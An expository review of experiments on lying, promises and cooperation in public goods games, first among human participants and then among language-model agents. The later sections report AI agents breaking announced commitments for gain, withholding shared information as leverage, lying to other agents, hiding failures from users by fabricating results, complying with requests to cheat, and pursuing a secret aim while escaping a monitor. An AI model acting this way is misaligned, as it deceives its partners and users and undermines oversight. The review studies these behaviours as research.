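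To choose between the two explanations, the researchers ran another version in which the informed player made her decision before reporting "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". The payoffs and the cost of avoiding a lie were the same as before, but the message was no longer a promise. The share who kept their money at the intermediate return rose to 83 per cent, about the same as when players talked about the return. This favours the second explanation, because people who would have kept a promise to contribute were apparently willing to lie about having contributed.

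Even here, two thirds of those who could make a promise kept their money. Partners were wary of messages, contributing 53 per cent of the time after "I contribute" and 61 per cent after "the return is high", compared with 88 per cent when they could see that the informed player had contributed. When there were no messages, they contributed 39 per cent of the time.

### The Cologne experiment

Skippers' logbooks and colleagues' accounts of their work report past actions, so they lack whatever force a promise has. Irlenbusch and Ter Meer tested such reports in the linear public goods game described earlier. They had 276 students in Cologne play in fixed groups of four for 15 rounds. After contributing, most players told their group how much they had contributed, and they could name any number from 0 to 20.

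Some groups then saw everyone's true contributions, and others saw only the announcements. In the remaining groups, the computer showed either the true contribution or the announcement, choosing separately for each player with equal probability, and nobody knew which they were seeing. The numbers appeared anonymously and in random order, so players couldn't follow one person from round to round. They learned the true totals only at the end. In some groups, players could also spend points to punish one another.

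| What players saw | Punishment possible | Average contribution | Average overstatement | Average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True contributions | Yes | 17.49 | – | €11.42 |
| True contributions half the time | Yes | 10.68 | 4.00 | €9.03 |
| True contributions half the time | No | 5.03 | 5.83 | €9.91 |
| Announcements only | Yes | 6.79 | 10.35 | €9.71 |
| Announcements only | No | 5.24 | 10.54 | €9.94 |

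(The second chapter of Ter Meer's thesis gives the average contribution with true feedback as 16.43, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

Less than a third of announcements were true. About 10 per cent of players never lied, 22 per cent always lied, and the rest lied sometimes. In groups that saw only announcements, players overstated their contributions by more than 10 points on average. This was about three quarters of the maximum possible overstatement, which was 13 to 15 points because they had contributed between 5 and 7.

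Partial checking roughly halved the exaggeration. Players who knew that the computer might show their true contribution exaggerated by only about two fifths of the amount possible, although the others couldn't tell who had lied and lying carried no fine. A false announcement may have been less useful because the group saw it only half the time. Ter Meer suggests that even weak monitoring may have made lying more uncomfortable. That would fit the Nottingham experiment by Abeler and colleagues, in which people lied less when a computer recorded their draw.

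### How cooperation broke down

Conditional cooperators contribute more when they believe others are contributing more, which gives players a reason to exaggerate their own contributions. False figures can even help the whole group if people believe them. Ter Meer describes an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which the experimenters overstated the group's average contribution by 25 per cent. Contributions rose, as long as generous players didn't realise that they were giving more than the average.

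In Cologne, players knew that others could lie, and so many lied that a high announcement was weak evidence of a high contribution. After each round, players estimated what each of the others had really given. In groups that saw only announcements, people who had given close to 20 points were thought to have given 7 or 8 on average. In groups that saw the true figures half the time, the average estimate for such people was 11 or 12.

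Discounting announcements can by itself ruin cooperation. Suppose four honest conditional cooperators each give 20 points, announce it truthfully, and then match what they think the others gave. If they discounted announcements as heavily as the Cologne players did, they would give only 7 or 8 points each in the next round, although nobody had lied or tried to free-ride. Real players don't match one another so exactly, but the experiment showed a similar pattern. Players who saw true figures half the time gave more after rounds with high displayed contributions. This response was much weaker when they saw only announcements, and it disappeared if they also had no way to punish.

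Punishment could not make up for the lost trust. With true feedback, players mainly fined low contributors, who then gave more. When the feedback was true only half the time, players who had given 15 points or more received significantly more fines than under true feedback. The punishers mostly didn't mean to punish generosity. When Ter Meer sorted the fines by what the punisher believed the target had given, the difference from true feedback disappeared. But generous players who were fined tended to give less afterwards, whatever the punisher had intended. Fines also did less to make low contributors give more than they did under true feedback.

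Even so, the combination of partial checking and punishment raised the average contribution from 5.03 to 10.68 points. Earnings fell because the fines cost more than the extra contributions produced. Each contributed point adds 0.6 points to the group's total income, so the extra 5.65 points per player raised each player's income by about 3.4 points a round, on average. But players spent an average of 0.53 points fining each of the other three members, or about 1.6 points in all, and lost three times as much to the fines they received. Punishment cost the average player about 6.4 points a round, leaving them about 3 points worse off than players in groups that could not punish.

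Groups that saw only announcements punished much less, perhaps because they saw little point in it, and they fined low contributors hardly more than high ones. Fined players could announce a higher number instead of giving more, and low contributors in these groups didn't increase their contributions after a fine. In all of the groups, players imposed no extra fines on people they thought were lying.

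Lies may not explain all of this. Irlenbusch and Ter Meer had no groups with true feedback but without punishment, and in most public goods experiments without punishment, contributions decline even when everyone can see them. The low contributions in groups without punishment may therefore have little to do with hidden information. Unreliable reports did the clearest damage to punishment, which worked well when players could see what others had really contributed, but badly or not at all when they couldn't.

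### Who believed the lies

Players discounted one another's announcements, but not by enough. In groups that saw only announcements and could punish, players announced contributions of 17.1 points on average. They believed the others had given about 8.7 points, but the others had given 6.8.

The most generous players were the most easily deceived. After the game, Ter Meer and Irlenbusch had players make 32 choices about dividing points with a stranger, then compared the 14 players from these groups who shared the most with the 27 who shared nothing or were spiteful.

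| | Most generous players | Least generous players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution | 11.55 | 4.56 |
| Average announcement | 18.11 | 16.84 |
| Points they subtracted from others' announcements | 4.29 | 10.44 |
| Average earnings | €8.95 | €10.14 |

The least generous players were roughly right about what others gave. Generous players seem to have assumed that others behaved as they did, which made high announcements sound plausible to them. More than half of their guesses put the other player's contribution at 18 points or more, compared with 9 per cent of the selfish players' guesses. Generous players were willing to fine people they thought had given almost nothing, but they rarely suspected anyone of this, so liars escaped their fines.

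This comparison rests on few people, and the players made the sharing choices after 15 rounds in which some had probably felt cheated. Still, the generous players were no more honest than the selfish ones. When they gave less than 20 points, they announced the true figure only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the selfish players. Their announcements were closer to the truth mainly because they had given more and had less room to exaggerate. Willingness to contribute and dislike of lying thus seem to be separate traits, and a group can't count on the same people having both.

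### Announcing before contributing

The Cologne players announced their contributions after they could no longer change them. Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, examined announcements made before players contributed. Groups of four at Brown University played ten rounds of a similar game, with 10 experimental dollars each and the same return from the pot. Before each round, players typed an amount they might contribute, saw the others' figures, and could revise their own for up to 90 seconds. They then made their real contributions, which everyone saw.

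The announcements had no effect on average contributions, but they widened the differences between groups. Some groups used the announcements to coordinate and became more cooperative than even the best groups without them. In others, players announced high figures and gave little, and cooperation fell below that of the worst groups without announcements. Players therefore took the announcements seriously, which the average alone does not show. People who announced more tended to contribute more, and where players could punish each other, they tended to punish those who gave less than they had announced.

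Bochet and Putterman then let players follow their numbers with a ready-made statement promising a particular amount. They told players in the instructions that the promise wasn't binding. The option significantly increased contributions and earnings in groups that could punish. The effect of promises without punishment is less clear, because the abstract reports no significant gain but the introduction describes an improvement.

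Unlike the Cologne players, these players could see afterwards who had broken a promise. Ter Meer cites experiments by Wilson and Sell and by Cason and Khan as evidence that talking beforehand helps even when contributions stay hidden. But Bochet and Putterman describe Wilson and Sell's numerical announcements as ineffective, so the benefit may depend on letting people use their own words.

### Punishing people because of false records

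False information can harm a group even when nobody lies. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner had groups of three in Sydney play 50 rounds in which each player gave either all 20 of their tokens or none. Every token given returned 0.5 to each member. Players saw accurate records in half of the versions. In the others, one contribution in ten was wrongly shown as "no contribution", while players who gave nothing were always recorded correctly.

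| Punishment | Average contribution, accurate records | Average contribution, some false records | Earnings per round, accurate records | Earnings per round, some false records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| A point spent takes 3 | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| A point spent takes 6 | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

When records were accurate, groups earned more as punishment became harsher. When some records were false, groups with ordinary punishment earned the least, though the difference between them and groups without punishment was significant in some statistical tests but not others.

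False records become a bigger problem as cooperation improves, because a larger share of recorded refusals are really contributions. In the groups with harsh punishment and false records, players contributed about 80 per cent of the time. In 100 decisions, about 8 contributions would be recorded as refusals, alongside 20 real refusals, so nearly three in ten recorded refusals would be false. In the groups with ordinary punishment, where players contributed a little under half the time, only about 8 per cent of recorded refusals were false. Members of a cooperative group therefore have more reason to doubt a bad record, but players went on punishing. Contributors who paid fines became less likely to contribute in the next round, although those with a false record reacted less strongly than others.

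The errors in Cologne ran in the opposite direction from those in Sydney. A recorded contribution in Sydney was always real, so players could rely on good news, but they couldn't in Cologne, where players exaggerated. This probably does more harm to conditional cooperators, who need to believe good news before they give.

The Sydney results can also roughly stand in for the comparison missing from Cologne. With accurate records and no punishment, players contributed 5.59 of their 20 tokens, about as much as the Cologne players who couldn't punish. The two games differ in length, group size and returns, so the match may be a coincidence. But it supports the suspicion that honest reports would not have sustained cooperation in the Cologne groups that couldn't punish.

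### Why people lied more than they do about dice

Participants in the die-roll studies took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. The Cologne players who relied on announcements exaggerated by about three quarters of the maximum possible amount. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since an exaggerated announcement earned nothing by itself. That makes the contrast more puzzling, because people lied more where lying paid less reliably. None of these experiments tests why, so the explanations below are inferences.

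Someone who truthfully reports a low die roll reveals only bad luck and looks honest, whereas someone who truthfully reports a low contribution reveals that she let the group down. The wish to look good, which seems to restrain lying about dice, may therefore encourage lying about contributions. This would explain why Cologne players exaggerated so much even when they faced no punishment and their announcements had little effect on what others gave. It would also explain why so many players in *Lying about what you know or about what you do?* kept their money when they only had to report their decision afterwards.

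Honest and dishonest people are also equally likely to get low rolls, but people choose their own contributions, so those who gave little in Cologne may have included a disproportionate number who didn't mind lying. The generous players often lied too, which suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

Some players who exaggerated may not have felt they were deceiving anyone. If everybody subtracts 8 or 10 points from what they hear, a player who gave 12 points and announces 12 leads the others to think she gave almost nothing. She would have to announce 20 for them to believe she gave 12. The skippers who exaggerated in the model by Kartik and colleagues were in the same position. A player who minds misleading people more than she minds saying something false might therefore inflate her announcement.

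Repetition is a less convincing explanation. The Cologne players had 15 rounds to discover the benefits of lying, but in die-roll experiments, people who reported many times in the same session became only slightly less honest.

Even if the Cologne players had been as honest as people are about dice, their honesty would probably not have been enough to sustain cooperation. In the partnership model, the share of honest agents must be greater than *c*/*b*, the cost of a payment divided by its benefit. In the Cologne game, giving a point costs a player 0.6 points, and she receives 1.2 points from the other three if each of them gives one. If these figures stand in for *c* and *b*, more than half of the players must be reliably honest. At most 39 per cent of the newcomers in the Zurich dice experiment were reliably honest, and only about 10 per cent of the Cologne players never lied.

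## Whether current AI agents report truthfully and keep their word

Language models are AI systems that reply to text prompts. Developers increasingly use them as agents that negotiate, divide up work and deal with other agents. False reports are easier to detect in models than in people, because a researcher who asks a model to report a number has to put that number in the prompt. He can then check each report instead of inferring lies from a group's average. But the payoffs are usually only numbers in the prompt too, so it is unclear what a model gives up by telling the truth, whereas a student who truthfully reports a low die roll in an experiment earns less money.

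### What models report about private information

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave each model the true state *t* (a number between 0 and 1), the sender's bias *b* and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The receiver was a statistical program, or decoder, that learned from a model's other messages what state each message implied. The researchers used five biases and 200 states, and collected 39,569 replies. Some prompts were neutral, some instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and some said that accurate and honest communication was important.

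Under all three kinds of prompt, the models typically stated a number close to *t* + *b*. When the bias was zero, they reported the state exactly. When it was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of *t* + *b*. With a state of 0.5 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message would be "0.62". A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, and so learn far more about the state than any equilibrium allows.

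| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

(The percentages measure how much the messages reveal about which twentieth of the scale contains the state. The averages leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its replies.)

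It is hard to say whether this is honest, because the prompts didn't specify what a number should stand for. If "0.62" describes the state, it is false, and telling the models that honesty was important made hardly any difference. But a model may have meant "0.62" as the action it recommended, in which case the message truthfully reports what the sender would like. The same pattern would also come from a sender who expects to be taken literally, or from one whose dislike of lying has strength *k* = 1 in the model by Kartik and colleagues.

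The result also doesn't necessarily show that the models failed to strategise. Because the decoder learned from each model's own messages, it corrected for any constant exaggeration. A sender does best with such a receiver by being as clear as possible, because the receiver's errors add to the sender's own loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that the experiment can't show what models would do if vagueness benefited them.

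### When the prompt hints at the equilibrium

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium at all, the researchers told them in the prompt that an equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and how many there are. The four newer models, which reason in text before they answer, then often named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without this kind of reasoning almost never named one.

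A model might get this right by working out the equilibrium, by recalling a standard formula, or just by producing as many intervals as the prompt mentions. To test for the last possibility, a further experiment gave a number that was too high by two, so that no such equilibrium existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly replied with labels such as "Interval 9", so when the hint was correct, it may have succeeded partly by following the hint.

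The researchers first got the opposite result because of a mistake in the decoder. It took the first number in each message as the report, which worked for "0.62" but not for the replies to the hint, where it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. GPT-5.5 therefore seemed to distinguish only two intervals at a bias of 0.01, although 80 per cent of its messages had stated intervals from the seven-part equilibrium. With a separate rule for each kind of message, the decoder found six. The researchers also checked the wording of the messages without the decoder. The finding that models add their bias is less exposed to this kind of error because it comes from comparing plain numbers with the true states.

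Several of the models can therefore be strategically vague when a prompt hints at it, but they don't do it unprompted. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

### Announcements that researchers wrote for the model

Promises are a harder test, because a model can gain by breaking one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six well-known games for three to five players. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They covered every distinct combination of announcements, and on average the models departed from their own announcement in 56.6 per cent of situations.

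This number depends heavily on the experiment's design. One of the six games is the linear public goods game, in which each player has 5 tokens and the pot grows by half. A selfish player gives nothing, whatever he has announced. If he has announced each amount from 0 to 5 equally often, he breaks five announcements in six, or 83 per cent. Three of the models did exactly this.

| Model | Departures from announcements, all six games | Departures in the public goods game |
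| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% |

(The public goods figures are averages over the three group sizes.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B have the same overall rate, but in the public goods game one kept more than half of its announcements, while the other kept its word only when it had announced that it would give nothing.

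Some departures from announced plans also helped everybody. In a fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the other two have announced four each and the prompt says that the model has announced two. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one, the lake survives, but Shi and colleagues still count this as a lie. They do separate such cases from selfish ones, and found that models took 73 per cent of their opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38 per cent of their opportunities to gain at its expense.

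The main objection to the experiment is that the models never chose to promise anything. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and argue that a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably break its own. Vanberg's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because a promise made by somebody else barely changed people's behaviour, and an announcement in a prompt may resemble such a promise. Shi and colleagues also instructed the models to maximise their final payout, so a model that reduced its payout to keep an announcement would have disregarded an instruction.

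Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the explanations models gave in 20,428 cases where they departed from what they had announced. In 54 per cent of cases, the explanation either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Shi and colleagues report that most models broke their word without showing any awareness of it, but this was true of most explanations for only four of the nine models. The share was 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so models may have left out the announcement to keep their explanations short.

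### Announcements that models make themselves

In a second paper, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that included what it meant to do and what it would say. The agents then announced their intentions in turn, saw one another's announcements and chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

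When all five agents used the same model, how often they broke their word depended greatly on the game.

| Model | Game with the fewest broken announcements | Game with the most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest link, 0% | Volunteer's dilemma, 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest link, 15.3% | Diner's dilemma, 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Fishing, 10.2% | El Farol bar, 98.6% |

Claude's behaviour varied widely between games. It kept every announcement in the weakest-link game and broke every one in the first round of the diner's dilemma. However, the range of 0 to 98.6 per cent that the paper gives for a single model combines Claude's lowest figure with Llama's highest.

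The first view explains part of this. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent who expects the others to work hard does best to work hard too, so a promise of effort is self-committing. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive meal adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays only 1.2, so she gains 3.8 whatever the others order. She therefore gains by breaking a promise to order the cheap meal, even though each diner ends with 3 if all five order it and only 2 if all five order the expensive one.

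But agents can break their word without cheating the others. In this game, GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, so a measure of honesty alone would rate the two groups the same. But the Llama agents announced the expensive meal and nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 on average.

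When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned to in private. In the games where models broke their word most, more than 90 per cent of the departures were planned. But in the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers, only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's departures were planned. Shi and colleagues point out that the plans models write down may not reflect how they reach decisions. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

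### Honesty without cooperation in mixed groups

When Claude and GPT agents played the diner's dilemma together, nearly 90 per cent of their first-round announcements were false. They promised the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they had stopped lying but still did not cooperate. They announced the expensive meal and ordered it, like the selfish player who is unwilling to lie and admits to keeping his 20 points. Each agent still earned 2, but their average trust in one another had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale.

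In mixed groups, a single Llama agent earned less than the others. It averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude. The earnings gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

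Shi and colleagues attribute this to a disagreement about what announcements mean. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap meal when they said they would, while GPT and Claude did not consider themselves or anyone else bound. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the others, which fits this explanation. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap meal among themselves after announcing the opposite, so some of their losses may come from a general tendency to choose it. Either way, an agent that trusts announcements can lose a lot to partners who don't mean them. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where following an announcement gives less to the player who made it.

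### Reporting on a person's behalf

People can also have an AI agent report for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) studied this with tasks that included die-roll reports like those in Zurich. Participants instructed the agent and earned more if it cheated. They sought more cheating when they could get it without explicitly asking for it, for instance by giving the agent a general goal instead of exact rules.

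This resembles the way people prefer evasions to outright lies. Someone who tells an agent to aim for profit doesn't have to make a false statement or even request one, so his dislike of lying may restrain him less than when he reports the roll himself.

Some people gave instructions in ordinary language, either to language models or to other people. They did not always request cheating more often when the agent was a machine. The larger difference was in compliance, as the language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Adding explicit warnings about the task to the prompt reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Human agents are themselves reluctant to lie, and the models mostly provided no substitute for that reluctance. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

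### Where talk helps

Agents whose interests mostly agree can gain a lot from talking. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which letting each of four language models broadcast a single word raised cooperation in a stag hunt from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In the paper's own version, four different models each earned 10 if all of them hunted stag. An agent that hunted hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted stag without all the others earned nothing. With messages and no deceivers, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds.

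This stag hunt is less risky than those Charness gave his participants. An agent should hunt stag if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 3/10, whereas the threshold was at least 2/3 in Charness's versions.

El Mir and colleagues then made one of the four agents a permanent deceiver, which always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Catching a stag requires all four agents, so the group could never succeed. The other agents hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second, once they had seen the deception. They still did so 38 per cent of the time in the fifth and last round, when it could only lower their earnings. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in almost every game, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept returning to stag. The agents that switched earned 2.42 per round on average, and the others earned 0.45. Continued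 trust benefited nobody here, since the deceiver earned 3 whatever the others did.

When El Mir and colleagues told four agents that each could see messages only from its two neighbours, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the researchers restricted messages in the same way without telling the agents, all four did so in every round. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the warning made agents worry about the intentions of those they couldn't hear. However, the version without the warning also left out the number of players, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

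Messages can also make agents' behaviour more stable. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, for ten rounds each. In half the matches, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before acting. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Pairs that exchanged messages also earned more and reached mutual cooperation 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game.

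These results show that talk affects what agents do, but they provide little evidence about honesty because Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its action, regardless of what it had said. Much of the improvement also came from correcting strange behaviour. Without messages, two of the four models mostly switched actions every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Writing a sentence about what to do next may have helped these models settle on a choice, which is a different benefit from learning what a partner intends.

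### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent can leave its partners uninformed without saying anything false. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, set ten copies of a model to work on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed and answering every request.

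To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers reran the game with the program making all the requests, and then with it answering them all. The table shows the tasks the groups completed as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Models do everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
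| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the program answered requests on its behalf, so it understood the task. When it had to answer requests itself, the group failed. In its private notes, 39 per cent explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, although the game had no market and nothing to bargain over. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. A small bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

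The evidence is weak for the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues found practically no relation between capability and performance across the eight models. The contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini also disappears when the program makes the requests, since both then fall below 20 per cent. O3-mini's drop is odd, because it had answered 95 per cent of requests when the agents made their own. The program sent requests to every holder of a missing piece in every round, so some of the apparent withholding may be models failing to keep up with the volume.

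Still, o3's notes and its response to the bonus suggest that unwillingness played some part. An agent that said nothing false but shared little could be a poor partner even if it passed every test of truthful reporting.

### Prompted behaviour and stable preferences

In the die-roll experiments, many people gave up money to avoid lying, almost regardless of the stakes, which is evidence that they prefer to be honest. Similar evidence for a language model would have to show that it stays honest when the wording changes but the payoffs don't, and when the gain from lying changes. Most of the experiments above test a model with only one prompt or a few.

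When researchers varied the prompt, behaviour often changed. Cooperation in the stag hunt collapsed when agents learned that they couldn't hear everyone. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the prompt, rather than the models themselves, explains why some models persisted and others gave up easily. GPT-4o, for instance, permanently gave up on the stag in all 27 trials in groups of four with a deceiver, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that competed for shared resources and could declare whom they would attack next. They misled one another even without permission to lie. Permission made deception more frequent, mainly through bluffs and diversions.

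Some models behave inconsistently even under the same prompt. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed in 93 per cent of situations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 22 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B was the least predictable model, although it kept its assigned announcements most often.

The most stable pattern in these experiments is that agents added the bias to the true state, which they did under neutral, selfish and honest prompts. This is a consistent way of communicating, but agents that preferred to tell the truth would have reported the unadjusted number, at least when the prompt asked for honesty.

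None of the experiments on announcements multiplied the payoffs to test whether a larger gain would lead to more lying. The results of such a test would also be harder to interpret than with people. A model told to maximise its payout may break its word because it cares little about honesty or because it is following the instruction. A model that cares little about honesty would lie under many prompts, while one that is following the instruction might be scrupulous under different instructions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the instruction, vary the stakes and compare the same choices with and without a promise.

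The results may also date quickly. The table lists the models by year of release.

| Experiment | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 |
| Shi and colleagues, assigned announcements | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B | – |
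| Shi and colleagues, own announcements | – | GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| El Mir and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o | – | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Lorè and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B | – |
| Yadav and colleagues | – | o3, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – |

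By October 2026, newer models had replaced all of these except perhaps Kimi K3. The newest models in the table could state the equilibrium intervals, which older ones could not, so their successors might use strategies that were rare in these experiments.

Whether an agent's honesty depends on its prompt matters a lot to its partners. They may know which model it runs on and how often that model kept its word in tests, but they usually can't see its instructions, which are part of its hidden type. In the partnership model, agents keep paying only if a large enough share *h* of the others are honest. If honesty depends on the prompt, *h* depends on the people who write the prompts as much as on the models, and no test of the model alone can measure it.

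## Whether an honesty preference could stabilise cooperation among AI agents

AI developers can try to train a model to be honest, whereas people who want honest partners have to choose among existing people. Every copy of the model starts with the same disposition, and together the copies make far more reports than one person could, so others can judge them on a long record.

Some developers may deploy models that lie, and training a model to make money may make it less honest. A model that is honest with its user may also mislead agents that work for somebody else. An honesty preference could therefore support cooperation only if developers can train it to carry over to new settings and it survives training for profit. Other agents must also be able to tell that it is there, and enough agents must share it and stop cooperating with partners who admit to holding back.

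### Training honesty that carries over

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a model's honesty can extend beyond the situations it was trained on. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully told the user whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and instructed it to keep the aim confidential.

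When the researchers asked about secret aims afterwards, the original model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of cases. Further questions brought out between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. The training conversations had not mentioned secret aims.

The training made the model more honest but did not otherwise improve its behaviour. It pursued its secret aims as successfully as before and escaped a monitoring program just as often.

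The confessions also had limits. The model described its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out, so the experiment doesn't show that it would report its own contributions correctly. It confessed most readily when the questioning began with a multiple-choice question, and denied more when the researchers started with open questions. The questioner was an auditor who wasn't competing with the model for anything.

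It isn't always clear what honesty training teaches. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares several sets of training data on two Chinese Qwen models. Ordinary chat data, not designed to teach honesty, also produced high honesty scores. The same data with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, had almost no effect. The original data may therefore have made the models' values less Chinese instead of making the models more honest.

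*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that later training can also reduce honesty. Models trained on general and medical questions became less honest about the limits of their knowledge, though a repair method largely restored their honesty while preserving the new skills. Agents are not reliably honest even with their users. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 11 models and found that they typically hid their failures from users, for instance by guessing results or fabricating files. Changing the prompt helped only a little.

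### Honesty towards somebody else's agent

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where four employees let their personal agents staff a project. Alice and Carol both want to avoid Bob because of repeated harassment, and both have told colleagues so in confidence. One of them has to work with him, so their agents compete for the other task while a fourth agent keeps asking for reasons. The agents had instructions to handle the project and keep private matters private, and no instructions to deceive anyone.

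An agent in this position can stay honest by refusing to explain or by giving way. But of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 either made a false claim, for example about who was better suited to the task, or presented a different true consideration as their real reason. These 135 agents all ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. About 71 per cent of agents disclosed the real reason when they had no instruction about confidentiality, compared with 29 per cent with a moderate instruction and 1 per cent with a strong one.

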